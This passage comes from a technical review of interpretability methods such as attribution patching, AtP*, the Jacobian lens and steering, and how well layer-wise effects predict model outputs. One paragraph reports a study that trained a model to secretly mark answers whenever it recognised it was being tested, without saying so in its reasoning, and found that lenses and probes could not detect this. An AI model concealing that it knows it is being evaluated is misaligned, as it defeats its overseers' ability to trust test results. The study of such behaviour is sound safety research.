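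The pinned effect therefore describes a model whose pinned components cannot respond to the intervention, so it should not be used to predict what the real model will do. It is more useful when compared with the unpinned effect to test where compensation happens. In the invented example of sudden cancellation, the decoded effect shrank from −2.9 at layer 15 to −0.4 at layer 18 and ended at −0.3. A researcher could repeat that intervention with layers 16 to 18 pinned. If the effect at the output returns to nearly −3, those layers were cancelling it. If it stays near −0.3, either layers after 18 can also compensate or the lens overstated the effect at layer 15.

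## Estimating the effect on the output from derivatives

Most of the methods so far need a new run of the model for every intervention. That is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, but not for single neurons in a large model. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B computes 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Derivatives make it possible to estimate effects without a separate run for each intervention. A derivative gives the rate at which the output starts to change as an activation moves, and multiplying this rate by the planned change in the activation gives an estimate of the effect on the output.

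### Attribution patching

Developers train models with backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and applies the chain rule at each layer. One backward pass gives the derivative of the output measure with respect to every activation in the model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models in 2022, uses these derivatives to approximate activation patching. Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt. Let g be the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output measure with respect to each entry of a, taken in the clean run. Then

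estimated total effect = (a′ − a) · g.

One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. The gradient accounts for all later layers, so this estimates the total effect, but it assumes that each layer responds in proportion to the change.

The three-layer example from the first section shows when that assumption holds. Layer 1 adds 4, which brings the score to 5. Layer 2 raises the score to 4 if it is lower, and layer 3 subtracts a fifth of the score. In the normal run, each point from layer 1 therefore adds 0.8 to the final score, so the gradient is 0.8. Suppose we now remove part or all of layer 1's contribution.

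| Amount removed from layer 1 | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −3.2 | −0.8 |

The estimate is exact until the score reaches layer 2's threshold. After that, layer 2 offsets any further loss, but the estimate continues in a straight line, so it is four times too large for complete removal. Where the slope changes gradually, the estimate omits roughly ½(a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a), where H contains the same second derivatives that cause components to interact. Doubling a change then roughly quadruples the error.

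The estimate of −3.2 equals the effect we found in the previous section by pinning layer 2. A backup that is inactive in the normal run doesn't respond to a tiny change, so attribution patching leaves out its response, just as pinning does. But the derivative includes layer 3's response, because layer 3 always subtracts the same share. Like the pinned effect, the estimate is a better measure of what layer 1 contributes than of what the model will do without it.

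### AtP* and the components that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank components, then test the highest-ranked ones with activation patching. The tests expose any overestimates, but they never test components with estimates near zero. They therefore looked for important components whose effect the gradient underestimates, and found two common causes of these underestimates.

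One source of error is attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the gap between their match scores. On the clean prompt, z is 6 and the weight is 0.998. Substituting the query from the corrupted prompt lowers z to −2 and the weight to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at z = 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient gives an estimated drop of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. AtP*, the improved method, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only to estimate how they change the output. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

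The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the linear approximation overstates the effect through the later layer by 10 per cent, it gives −4.95 for that effect and 0.05 for the total, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

To prevent this, AtP* blocks the gradient through each layer in turn, a step called GradDrop:

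1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save every component's activation.
2. For each layer k of the L layers, run a backward pass in which the gradient through layer k's contribution to the residual stream is zero. The gradient can still bypass the layer along the residual connection.
3. Multiply each component's change by each of the L gradients, which gives L estimates per component.
4. Add up the absolute values of these estimates and divide by L − 1.
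5. With many prompt pairs, average the results. Then rank the components and test the top ones with activation patching.

To first order, blocking the gradient through a layer has the same effect as holding that layer's output at its clean value, so GradDrop is a linear version of witness pinning that takes little compute. In a 24-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example would leave an estimate of 5, because only the direct effect remains. Blocking the component's own layer would leave 0, and blocking each of the other 22 would leave 0.05. The result is (5 + 0 + 22 × 0.05)/23, or about 0.27. This is half the true effect but five times the plain estimate, so the component is much more likely to be tested.

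GradDrop needs L backward passes, or about half as much work if the researcher reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When Pythia 12B had to name Spain as Barcelona's country, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if later layers had cancelled most of what the neurons wrote. A third had no direct effect, so if cancellation was why attribution patching missed it, paths through later layers must have cancelled each other.

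The benefit is limited, though. Plain attribution patching found important components with fewer runs than the other shortcuts tested. For attention components on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop also helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method for single prompt pairs and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

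AtP* evaluates how well gradient estimates rank components by their effect, but not how close the estimated sizes are to the real ones. GradDrop also takes absolute values, which discards the sign of the effect. The tests cover only neurons and parts of attention heads, and the paper suggests that gradients may be less accurate for whole layers, where the change is larger. For a single edit to the residual stream, running the model with the edit takes little compute and is much more reliable than estimating its effect from gradients.

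### The Jacobian lens

The gradient in attribution patching applies to one prompt and one output measure. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses derivatives to build a more general tool, the Jacobian lens. (A plain-language summary, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), came out with it.) For each layer m, Gurnee and colleagues compute the matrix

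J(m) = the average of ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(m, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

Here h(m, t) is the residual stream after layer m at position t. The matrix describes how a small change at layer m typically changes the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. The readout puts this matrix in place of the remaining layers:

JacobianLens(h(m)) = W · norm(J(m)·h(m)).

If J(m) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect on one particular prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead computes a separate linear map for each input, which reproduces the model's output on that input almost exactly. But such a map may not correctly predict how an intervention would change the output.

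To fit the lens, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Each passage takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for every entry of the final residual stream. Each backward pass gives one row of every layer's matrix. They then averaged the results over positions and passages. Ten passages were enough for the lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on the tests below. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they used the second-to-last layer as the target, because including the last one could make the readouts noisier.

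The matrix mixes effects on the next token with effects on much later tokens, so it doesn't directly estimate the change in the next token's score. A variant that keeps only t′ = t comes closer, but it leaves out any effect that reaches the output through other positions.

The lens also gives each token a direction v at each layer, the row of W·J(m) for that token. Researchers can steer along v, or ablate it by removing the stream's component in that direction. They can also swap two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse, so that c = V⁺h gives the amount of each in the stream. If c* is c with its two entries exchanged, the edited stream is

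h′ = h + V(c* − c).

If the stream contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit subtracts 2.5 units of the "spider" direction, adds 2.5 units of the "ant" direction and changes nothing else.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 without this swap and 6 with it, although the prompt names neither animal. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, a swap made the matching new answer the model's top prediction 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the answers directly took effect later in the model than swapping the animals, by about 17 per cent of its depth, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8".

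### Comparing lenses on unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted word. They measured how highly each lens ranked this concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and associations, and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens did worst, and almost never found the concept on associations and poetry, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

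For a question whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it showed only meaningless fragments in the first 58 per cent of the model. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent onwards, without showing the intermediate step.

The Jacobian lens's directions also had larger effects on the model than those of the other two lenses. On two-step questions, ablating its direction for the unspoken concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. Swaps using its directions succeeded more often in all three Claude models.

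However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Through most of the model, its predictions were further from the final output than those of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they wanted to find intermediate steps. But someone estimating an intervention's effect can't treat the decoded probabilities as forecasts of the final ones. The directions may indicate which edits will matter, but not how large their effects will be.

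The comparison also found that, in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the fixed vector it adds. That vector cancels in the difference between two runs, so the tuned lens would measure nearly the same effect as the logit lens in those layers.

### The depths where it works

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was most informative from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. At the start of this band, its readouts began to favour a few tokens strongly, and the same concept began to rank highest at consecutive positions. After 92 per cent, the readouts mostly switched to the next token. Even inside the band, the researchers could not make sense of some readouts.

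Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons for the noise in early layers. The layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or they may contain them in a form that can't be read using the average derivative. An experiment that didn't use the lens gives some support to the first reason. They blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38 per cent of the model's depth it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that something in the model changes at that depth, but it doesn't rule out the second reason.

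*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides evidence that averaging is part of the problem. Derivatives from different prompts mostly agree over a few layers, but over tens of layers they point in different directions and cancel when averaged. Wang and Reid measured the size of the average matrix on a scale where a matrix that passes everything on unchanged scores 1. In Ouro-2.6B, which runs the same 48 layers four times in succession, the average matrix scored 1.24 one layer before the target and between 0.13 and 0.3 more than a full loop away. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, decoding with the average derivative across 39 layers gave the model's final top prediction only 2 per cent of the time.

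Averaging can lose most of the vector and still preserve the direction for one concept. When Wang and Reid gave Qwen a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, "Italy" was still the top-ranked word after the same 39-layer step.

### Which directions survive averaging

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains why some directions still have an effect after derivative matrices are averaged across contexts. The average doesn't have to resemble any of the individual matrices. For example, if a small change along a direction raises the score of "Paris" by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it has a strong effect in every context.

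For a direction v of length 1, they write the strength of the average response as

‖J·v‖ = a(v) × ρ_lag(v) × ρ_context(v).

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the response, regardless of the response's direction. Lag coherence ρ_lag is the fraction of the magnitude left after averaging over later token positions, and context coherence ρ_context is the fraction of the remainder left after also averaging over contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the "Paris" example, the magnitude is 4 and the context coherence is 0, so the lens does not detect the direction. The lens favours directions whose effects are large, last over many tokens and are the same across contexts, such as directions that represent a document's topic.

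Ostrow and colleagues measured these three quantities in four open models. The lens's leading directions scored highest on all three and were consistently more coherent than random directions. The researchers then trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which they could control each quantity separately. In nearly every training run, the lens ranked the hidden variables in the order the theory predicted. The theory did not predict the exact size of the effects, and the tests on open models used only one layer and one dataset.

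A direction whose effect varies between prompts may therefore get a low score from the lens even if it has a large effect on the prompt under study. Attribution patching avoids this error by taking derivatives on that prompt.

The chain rule also fails for averaged derivatives. On a single prompt, the derivative across two blocks of layers is the product of the derivatives across each. Suppose both blocks double a change on one prompt and erase it on another. Each block's average derivative is then 1, so the product of the averages is 1, but the average derivative across both blocks is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Wang and Reid compared the product of averages with the true average by cosine similarity and found values between 0.69 and 0.95 in Qwen, but as low as 0.25 in Huginn, a model that repeats a four-layer core. A researcher therefore can't safely assume that a long-range lens can be built from short-range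 ones in every model.

In Ouro, the cosine was 0.94 or higher at the boundaries between loops, yet the average could not carry "Italy" from one loop to the next. Ouro's developers trained the model to produce a readable prediction at the end of each loop, and the next loop appears to rebuild the concept from that prediction. An edit to the concept lasted only if Wang and Reid repeated it in every remaining loop, much as researchers had to repeat their edits to Othello-GPT's board. So a lens can closely match a model's average behaviour and still fail for the concept a researcher wants to follow.

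### Checking readouts against behaviour

Like Zahedi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens can show a concept that the model isn't using. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer on nearly every trial when the task was to name the language, but when the task was to continue the text, the model still wrote in Spanish. The same decoded effect can therefore accompany a complete change in the output or almost none, depending on the task.

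Their results on two-step questions were more encouraging. They built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the lens part at its original value, success fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the new concept back along lens directions.

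Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether better decoding helps find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They knew the word that each behaviour involved and checked how highly each method ranked it. The Jacobian lens gave mixed results when it decoded differences in activations, the case closest to decoding an intervention. When it decoded differences in weights, it improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings, but it rarely improved the combined ranking because it also promoted the same unrelated words in many layers.

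A refined version, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, improved the weight-based ranking in all 12 settings. It groups similar activations into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each, and combines the eight matrices with weights chosen to reveal known intermediate steps. Clusters with incoherent readouts can get a negative weight. The improvement suggests that some of the original lens's noise comes from averaging over positions where the model does very different things. But the refined lens, too, gave mixed results on activation differences.

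In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from earlier activations whether each answer would contain the sign, using 22 scores based on how strongly the Jacobian lens favoured words about evaluation or deployment. None of the scores did consistently better than chance, and neither did linear probes or a model trained to answer questions about activations. They had fitted every method on the original Qwen model, and the fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents evaluation. Still, they consider this an easy case, because the tests contained obvious cues.

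### Large interventions and nonlinear compensation

A derivative accounts for compensation that grows in proportion to the change. If a late MLP normally erases part of what an earlier layer wrote, the gradient already includes that erasure. The corrections between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found were also nearly linear over a moderate range. But the gradient overestimates the damage when backup components start working only after a large loss. It underestimates the effect of a steering vector that moves the activation off a plateau, a region where small changes barely affect the output, because the gradient there is close to zero.

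Averaging over prompts can make this worse. Suppose the score in the three-layer model is below 4 on a tenth of ordinary prompts. On those prompts, layer 2 is active and cancels any small change, so the derivative is 0. On the rest, layer 2 is inactive and the derivative is 0.8. The average is 0.72, which is wrong for both groups. Using it to estimate the effect of removing layer 1 gives −2.88. On the original prompt, the prompt's own derivative gives −3.2, and the actual effect is −0.8.

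Taking derivatives at several strengths can correct for curvature. If g is the average gradient along the straight line from a to a′, instead of the gradient at a, then (a′ − a)·g is exactly the total effect. In the example, the gradient is 0.8 over the first quarter of the line and 0 after that, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −4 × 0.2 = −0.8. But each component needs its own series of runs, so this method loses the speed advantage of derivatives. With a single intervention, the researcher could run it and measure the effect directly.

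Derivatives are still useful after that run, because they can help to locate the nonlinear response. Let g(m) be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the residual stream after layer m, taken in the original run. At each layer after the intervention, compute

forecast(m) = g(m) · (h′(m) − h(m)),

summed over all token positions. Since g(m) already allows for the normal responses of the layers after m, the forecast is the same at every layer if the intervention is small. If it changes between two layers, the layer in between has responded out of proportion.

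When we remove layer 1 from the example, the forecast is −3.2 after layer 1 and −0.8 after layers 2 and 3, so it changes only at layer 2, the backup. The decoded score difference goes from −4 to −1 to −0.8, so it also changes at layer 3, even though that layer is only subtracting its usual fifth. In a real model, many layers would each add a little curvature, and the forecast would probably drift as well as jump. A large jump would still be a good reason to pin the layer where it happens and repeat the intervention.

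## How well layer-wise effects predict final behaviour

Researchers can measure how an intervention changes the next token on one prompt by running the altered model once, so they don't need to estimate that effect from an intermediate layer. They use layer-wise effects as a proxy for outcomes that take more work to measure, such as next-token scores on new prompts, the whole answer the model will write, or which layer is the best place to intervene. The same proxy can predict some of these outcomes well and others badly.

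### The next token

Prediction seems to get easier near the output. Stimulus-response alignment rose with depth, and the circuit-tracing predictions got worse as a perturbation passed through more layers. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, intervened at each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-VL-27B to measure the effect on the first token of a reply. They used 13 pairs of prompts that expressed the same message in different forms, where the model refused one form and answered the other. While the model processed the answered prompt, they replaced the residual stream at the last two positions with the values from the refused prompt, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the gap between the two runs' first-token logits each patch closed.

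| Layer patched | Median share of the gap closed | Cases where the first token switched |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | at most 0.03 | 0 of 13 |
| 37 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 45 | 0.47 | 6 |
| 48 | 0.60 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 52 | 0.88 | 12 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 13 |

The share stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 from layer 51 to layer 60. In 14 other cases, it was between 0.81 and 0.86 over the same layers.

The result at layer 64 would be the same for any pair of prompts, because the model computes the first token's logits from the last position's state after that layer, and copying that state copies the logits. Choosing the layer with the largest effect would therefore always pick the last one, which doesn't help locate where the model decides to refuse. The near-zero results before layer 25 are also easy to misread, because the patch covered only two positions and later attention heads could still get information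 about the original wording from the others.

Even for a single token, whether the model's choice changes depends on both the size of the score change and how close the competing tokens' scores were to begin with. At layer 50, the patch closed 80 per cent of the gap in the main cases and switched 9 of 13 first tokens. In the further cases, it closed 76 per cent of the gap but switched 13 of 14.

### The whole answer

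A patch can change the first token of a reply without changing the rest to match. To produce the second token, attention heads at the new position use keys and values that each layer computed from the residual stream at the prompt positions. A patch to the last layer's output is applied after all of these are computed, so it can affect the rest of the reply only through the first token. A patch at layer 52 also changes the keys and values that the remaining 12 layers compute at the patched positions.

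Xu and colleagues tested full responses separately. At layer 52, copying the states of the last 21 prompt positions restored the refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. But this patch covered 21 positions instead of two, so it doesn't show that closing 88 per cent of the first-token gap is enough to restore a refusal. A test in the opposite direction on seven other cases suggests that the number of positions matters. Copying only the last position's state from an answered prompt into a refused one removed the refusal in four cases at layers 51 to 54 and in five at layer 55. Copying the states of 22 positions removed it in all seven cases at each of these layers, and in seven new cases at layer 52.

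A steering vector can also produce the right answer with hardly any change in the decoded next token. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models on 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each steering vector was a function vector, which is the model's average last-token activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus its average on prompts without them. Nadaf then used the logit lens to measure how much more often the right answer was among the top ten tokens in the steered runs. The largest increase at any layer correlated with steering accuracy at between 0.52 and 0.88, depending on the model. Some of this correlation is probably guaranteed, because at the last layer the lens shows the model's own prediction.

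One exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where a vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital 88 per cent of the time. Yet at every layer, the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens in at most 7.8 per cent of steered runs. Nadaf concludes that such vectors change how the model processes the question in ways the output map cannot detect.

A difference in scoring may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. A steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens had to show the answer as the next token. A reply beginning "the city of Paris" would pass the first test but fail the second. If the lens covered the last layer, as it did in the unsteered runs, most correct replies must have begun with a token other than the answer. A fair comparison of a decoded effect with behaviour would score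 both at the same token.

The size of a layer-wise effect can also mislead when researchers compare models. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, added errors such as typos and wrong capitals to school mathematics problems and ran five models on the clean and corrupted versions. At each layer they averaged the residual stream over token positions and computed

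divergence = 1 − cos(clean average, corrupted average).

With three kinds of typing error, activations at the last layer diverged more in Llama 3 8B (0.066 to 0.105) than in Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model (0.016 to 0.023). But Llama still solved 87 to 90 per cent of the problems it could solve without the errors, compared with 60 to 72 per cent for Phi. The divergences are based on cosines, which may not be comparable between models because activations may share a larger common component in one model than in another.

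Within one model, divergence predicted failure only weakly. In the first half of Phi's layers, divergence was about the same for problems the errors caused the model to get wrong as for those it still got right. For most kinds of error, the difference grew to between 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations in the last few layers. If both groups are normally distributed, a difference of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen failure has a larger divergence than a randomly chosen success about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

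### Recovery during generation

A model can also undo the effect of steering after it has started to write, which McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call endogenous steering resistance. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, they asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain, for example, how to calculate a probability. On every generated token, they boosted a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic, at a strength where first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes began off topic, wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question while the steering continued.

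Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8 per cent the last attempt scored higher than the first. Each of the four smaller models restarted successfully in less than 1 per cent of responses. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 responses. These figures exclude responses in which a model drifted back to the topic without saying so, so they may understate how often models recover.

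This differs from the Hydra effect because the model can read the words it has already written. To test how much that matters, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic openings as if it had written them. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering seems to make restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

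What keeps the model on topic after a restart is less clear. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance when it continued from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage as long as a typical correction, and 54.5 when it continued from its own corrections. Having on-topic text to continue from thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism that resists the steering. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts by a quarter, which gives some support to the internal mechanism.

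A lens applied at the first generated token could correctly show that the steered topic was dominant, and the finished answer could still be about the original question. Whether the model returns to that question depends on text it hasn't generated yet, and also on the prompt. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. The same vector, with much the same effect on the first attempt, can therefore lead to quite different finished answers.

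### Scoring features and lenses by their effect on the output

Researchers can avoid some of these mismatches by testing a direction's effect on the output before they use it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did this for features that sparse autoencoders had learned from two Gemma 2 models. They applied the logit lens to each feature's direction and kept the 20 highest-ranked tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they boosted the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and took the listed token that the model now ranked highest. If p is its probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary, then

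P = (1 − r/V) · p, and output score = P with the boost − P without it.

If boosting a feature raises one of its tokens from almost zero probability to 0.3, making it the top-ranked token, the score is about 0.3. On a neutral prompt, the token's probability without the boost is close to zero, so one run per feature is enough.

Features with high input scores were common in the first half of the models, where output scores were near zero. High output scores appeared mainly in the last third, and few features scored highly on both. A layer 8 feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Boosting it moderately did nothing useful, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and could steer the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

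Arad and colleagues then generated text with each feature boosted and counted how many of the feature's 20 tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 or 0.6 across all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 across features with output scores above 0.9. Choosing the same number of features at random did not change the average. Even when only features from later layers were included, where output scores tend to be higher, selecting by output score raised the average from about 0.8 to the same range. So a one-token test on one prompt gives useful information about longer text.

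This comparison is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It combines scores for how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instructions. In Gemma 2 9B, selecting features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement claimed in the paper is relative to lower scores published earlier for the same kind of feature. Relative to the paper's own unfiltered results, the score at layer 31 rose by only about a fifth. Filtering also seems to drop the concepts whose features fail, which makes it easier to get a higher average from those that remain.

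In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared lenses, probes and sparse autoencoders by testing whether editing the features each method reads changes the model's output. For the logit lens, they raised the score of a word such as "yoga" at an intermediate layer, then used the pseudoinverse of the output map to convert the edited scores back to an activation. They tested four models with ten simple topics and 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic appeared in the output, and they had a language model rate the text for coherence. To compare methods at equal strength, they measured the length of each edit relative to that of the original activation.

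The lenses did best among the interpretability methods. The logit lens succeeded in about 50 per cent of cases and the tuned lens in about 60 per cent, with text nearly as coherent as normal. Probes classified every test sentence correctly but needed much larger edits. Reading a concept from an activation is therefore weak evidence that the same direction can control it. Sparse-autoencoder edits were nearly at right angles to the lens edits, even when both succeeded.

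However, the test favours lenses, because most topics are single words with their own directions in the output map. An edit may therefore succeed only because that direction reaches the output without later layers using it, as in the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues. On broader concepts, such as religion and writing in French, no intervention method worked consistently. Asking the model to write about the topic generally gave a better combination of success and coherence than any edit.

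### Choosing where to intervene

A layer-wise effect could still be useful if it showed researchers which layers to change. To test this, Labiosa and colleagues made three maps of each model, with one value per layer:

- Sensitivity is the divergence between the clean and corrupted runs.
- Causality is the share of failed problems that the model gets right when it receives the clean activation at that layer.
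- Repair is the gain in accuracy on corrupted problems from training an adapter in the five layers around it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed.

Layers with higher sensitivity tended to have lower causality in Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, where the rank correlations were −0.88 and −0.72. In these two models, copying the clean activations at every layer corrected at least 80 per cent of the failures, the researchers' threshold for trusting the patching results. The other three models fell below that threshold, and their correlations were −0.75 for Mistral 7B, +0.39 for Gemma 2 9B and +0.03 for Qwen2.5 7B.

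The two main correlations each rest on only three to five independent observations, because neighbouring layers among each model's 32 have similar values. With so few, any quantity that rises with depth will correlate strongly and negatively with one that falls. The Phi result is also puzzling, because the paper describes both the divergence and the benefit of patching as large in the early layers.

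The researchers then trained adapters in separate windows of layers, three times each. The table shows the average change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, for the three models whose results they considered usable.

| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
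| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

The table only partly supports Labiosa and colleagues' conclusion that the layers their diagnostics flagged were the worst places for an adapter. Patching worked best in roughly layers 1 to 8 of both Phi and Llama. Llama's worst window overlaps that range, but Phi's comes after it. Qwen's worst window had been picked in advance as the best, but using statistics of the weights and gradients, not patching. The researchers count their prediction as correct for Qwen and Llama and as a failure for Phi, where no window helped noticeably. Sensitivity was not always a bad guide, since in Qwen and Llama divergence grows towards the last layers, which were the least harmful sites.

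A layer's causal effect under patching can differ from how well an adapter there repairs errors, because patching supplies the exact clean activation for one problem, while an adapter applies a learned correction to every input. The correction changes what later layers receive even when the input has no errors. On clean problems, this disruption was greatest for adapters in the earliest layers, but those adapters did less harm than the ones in the middle, so disruption can't fully explain the harm. On multiple-choice questions, which don't require written reasoning, only one of 12 windows had a clear effect, a loss of 1.8 points. The damage may therefore build up over a long answer.

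A scoring error had earlier suggested the opposite conclusion. The first version of the test cut off each answer at 100 tokens, before many solutions had reached the final number. An adapter that shortened the solutions could therefore score better even if it made the reasoning worse. An adapter in layers 15 to 19 of Phi, trained with an extra penalty for changing the activations, appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. With a limit of 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The longer limit also changed the result for an adapter in Qwen from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5.

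Evidence on steering is also mixed. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports how much an instruction in the prompt changes each layer's contribution. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and personality trait, other researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer with a large change or the layer after it. This is some of the best evidence for using a layer-wise measure to choose where to steer, though accepting either of two layers makes a match more likely.

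A layer that works well for an intervention in one model may not work well in another. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors on 11 tasks in up to 36 models, trying every layer. It compared the accuracy at the best layer with the accuracy the same model reached when prompted with five worked examples. With default settings, the best layer reached half of that accuracy in only 47 per cent of the combinations of model and task. Searching over strengths and attention heads raised this to 76 per cent. The best layers varied widely, and some models did not respond at any layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also found that useful layers fall in narrow ranges that differ between models.

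*Steering off Course* also tested DoLa, a method that uses layer-wise predictions directly. DoLa compares the final prediction with one decoded from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown. It made the original Llama models more truthful but made little difference to most others. In the models with plotted decoded probabilities, the probabilities of right and wrong answers started to rise at the same layer, so the growth did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

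### Hidden contributions and overstated effects

Layer-wise effects are most useful for studying what the intact model does, because they can reveal a contribution that compensation hides from the output. Such a contribution may also matter in practice, because compensation that works on one set of prompts may not work on another. For example, a backup head that copies a name can help only if the name is in the prompt. An intervention that looks harmless in testing might therefore change the model's answers on other prompts. A large layer-wise effect is a reason to look for such prompts, though it isn't evidence that they exist.

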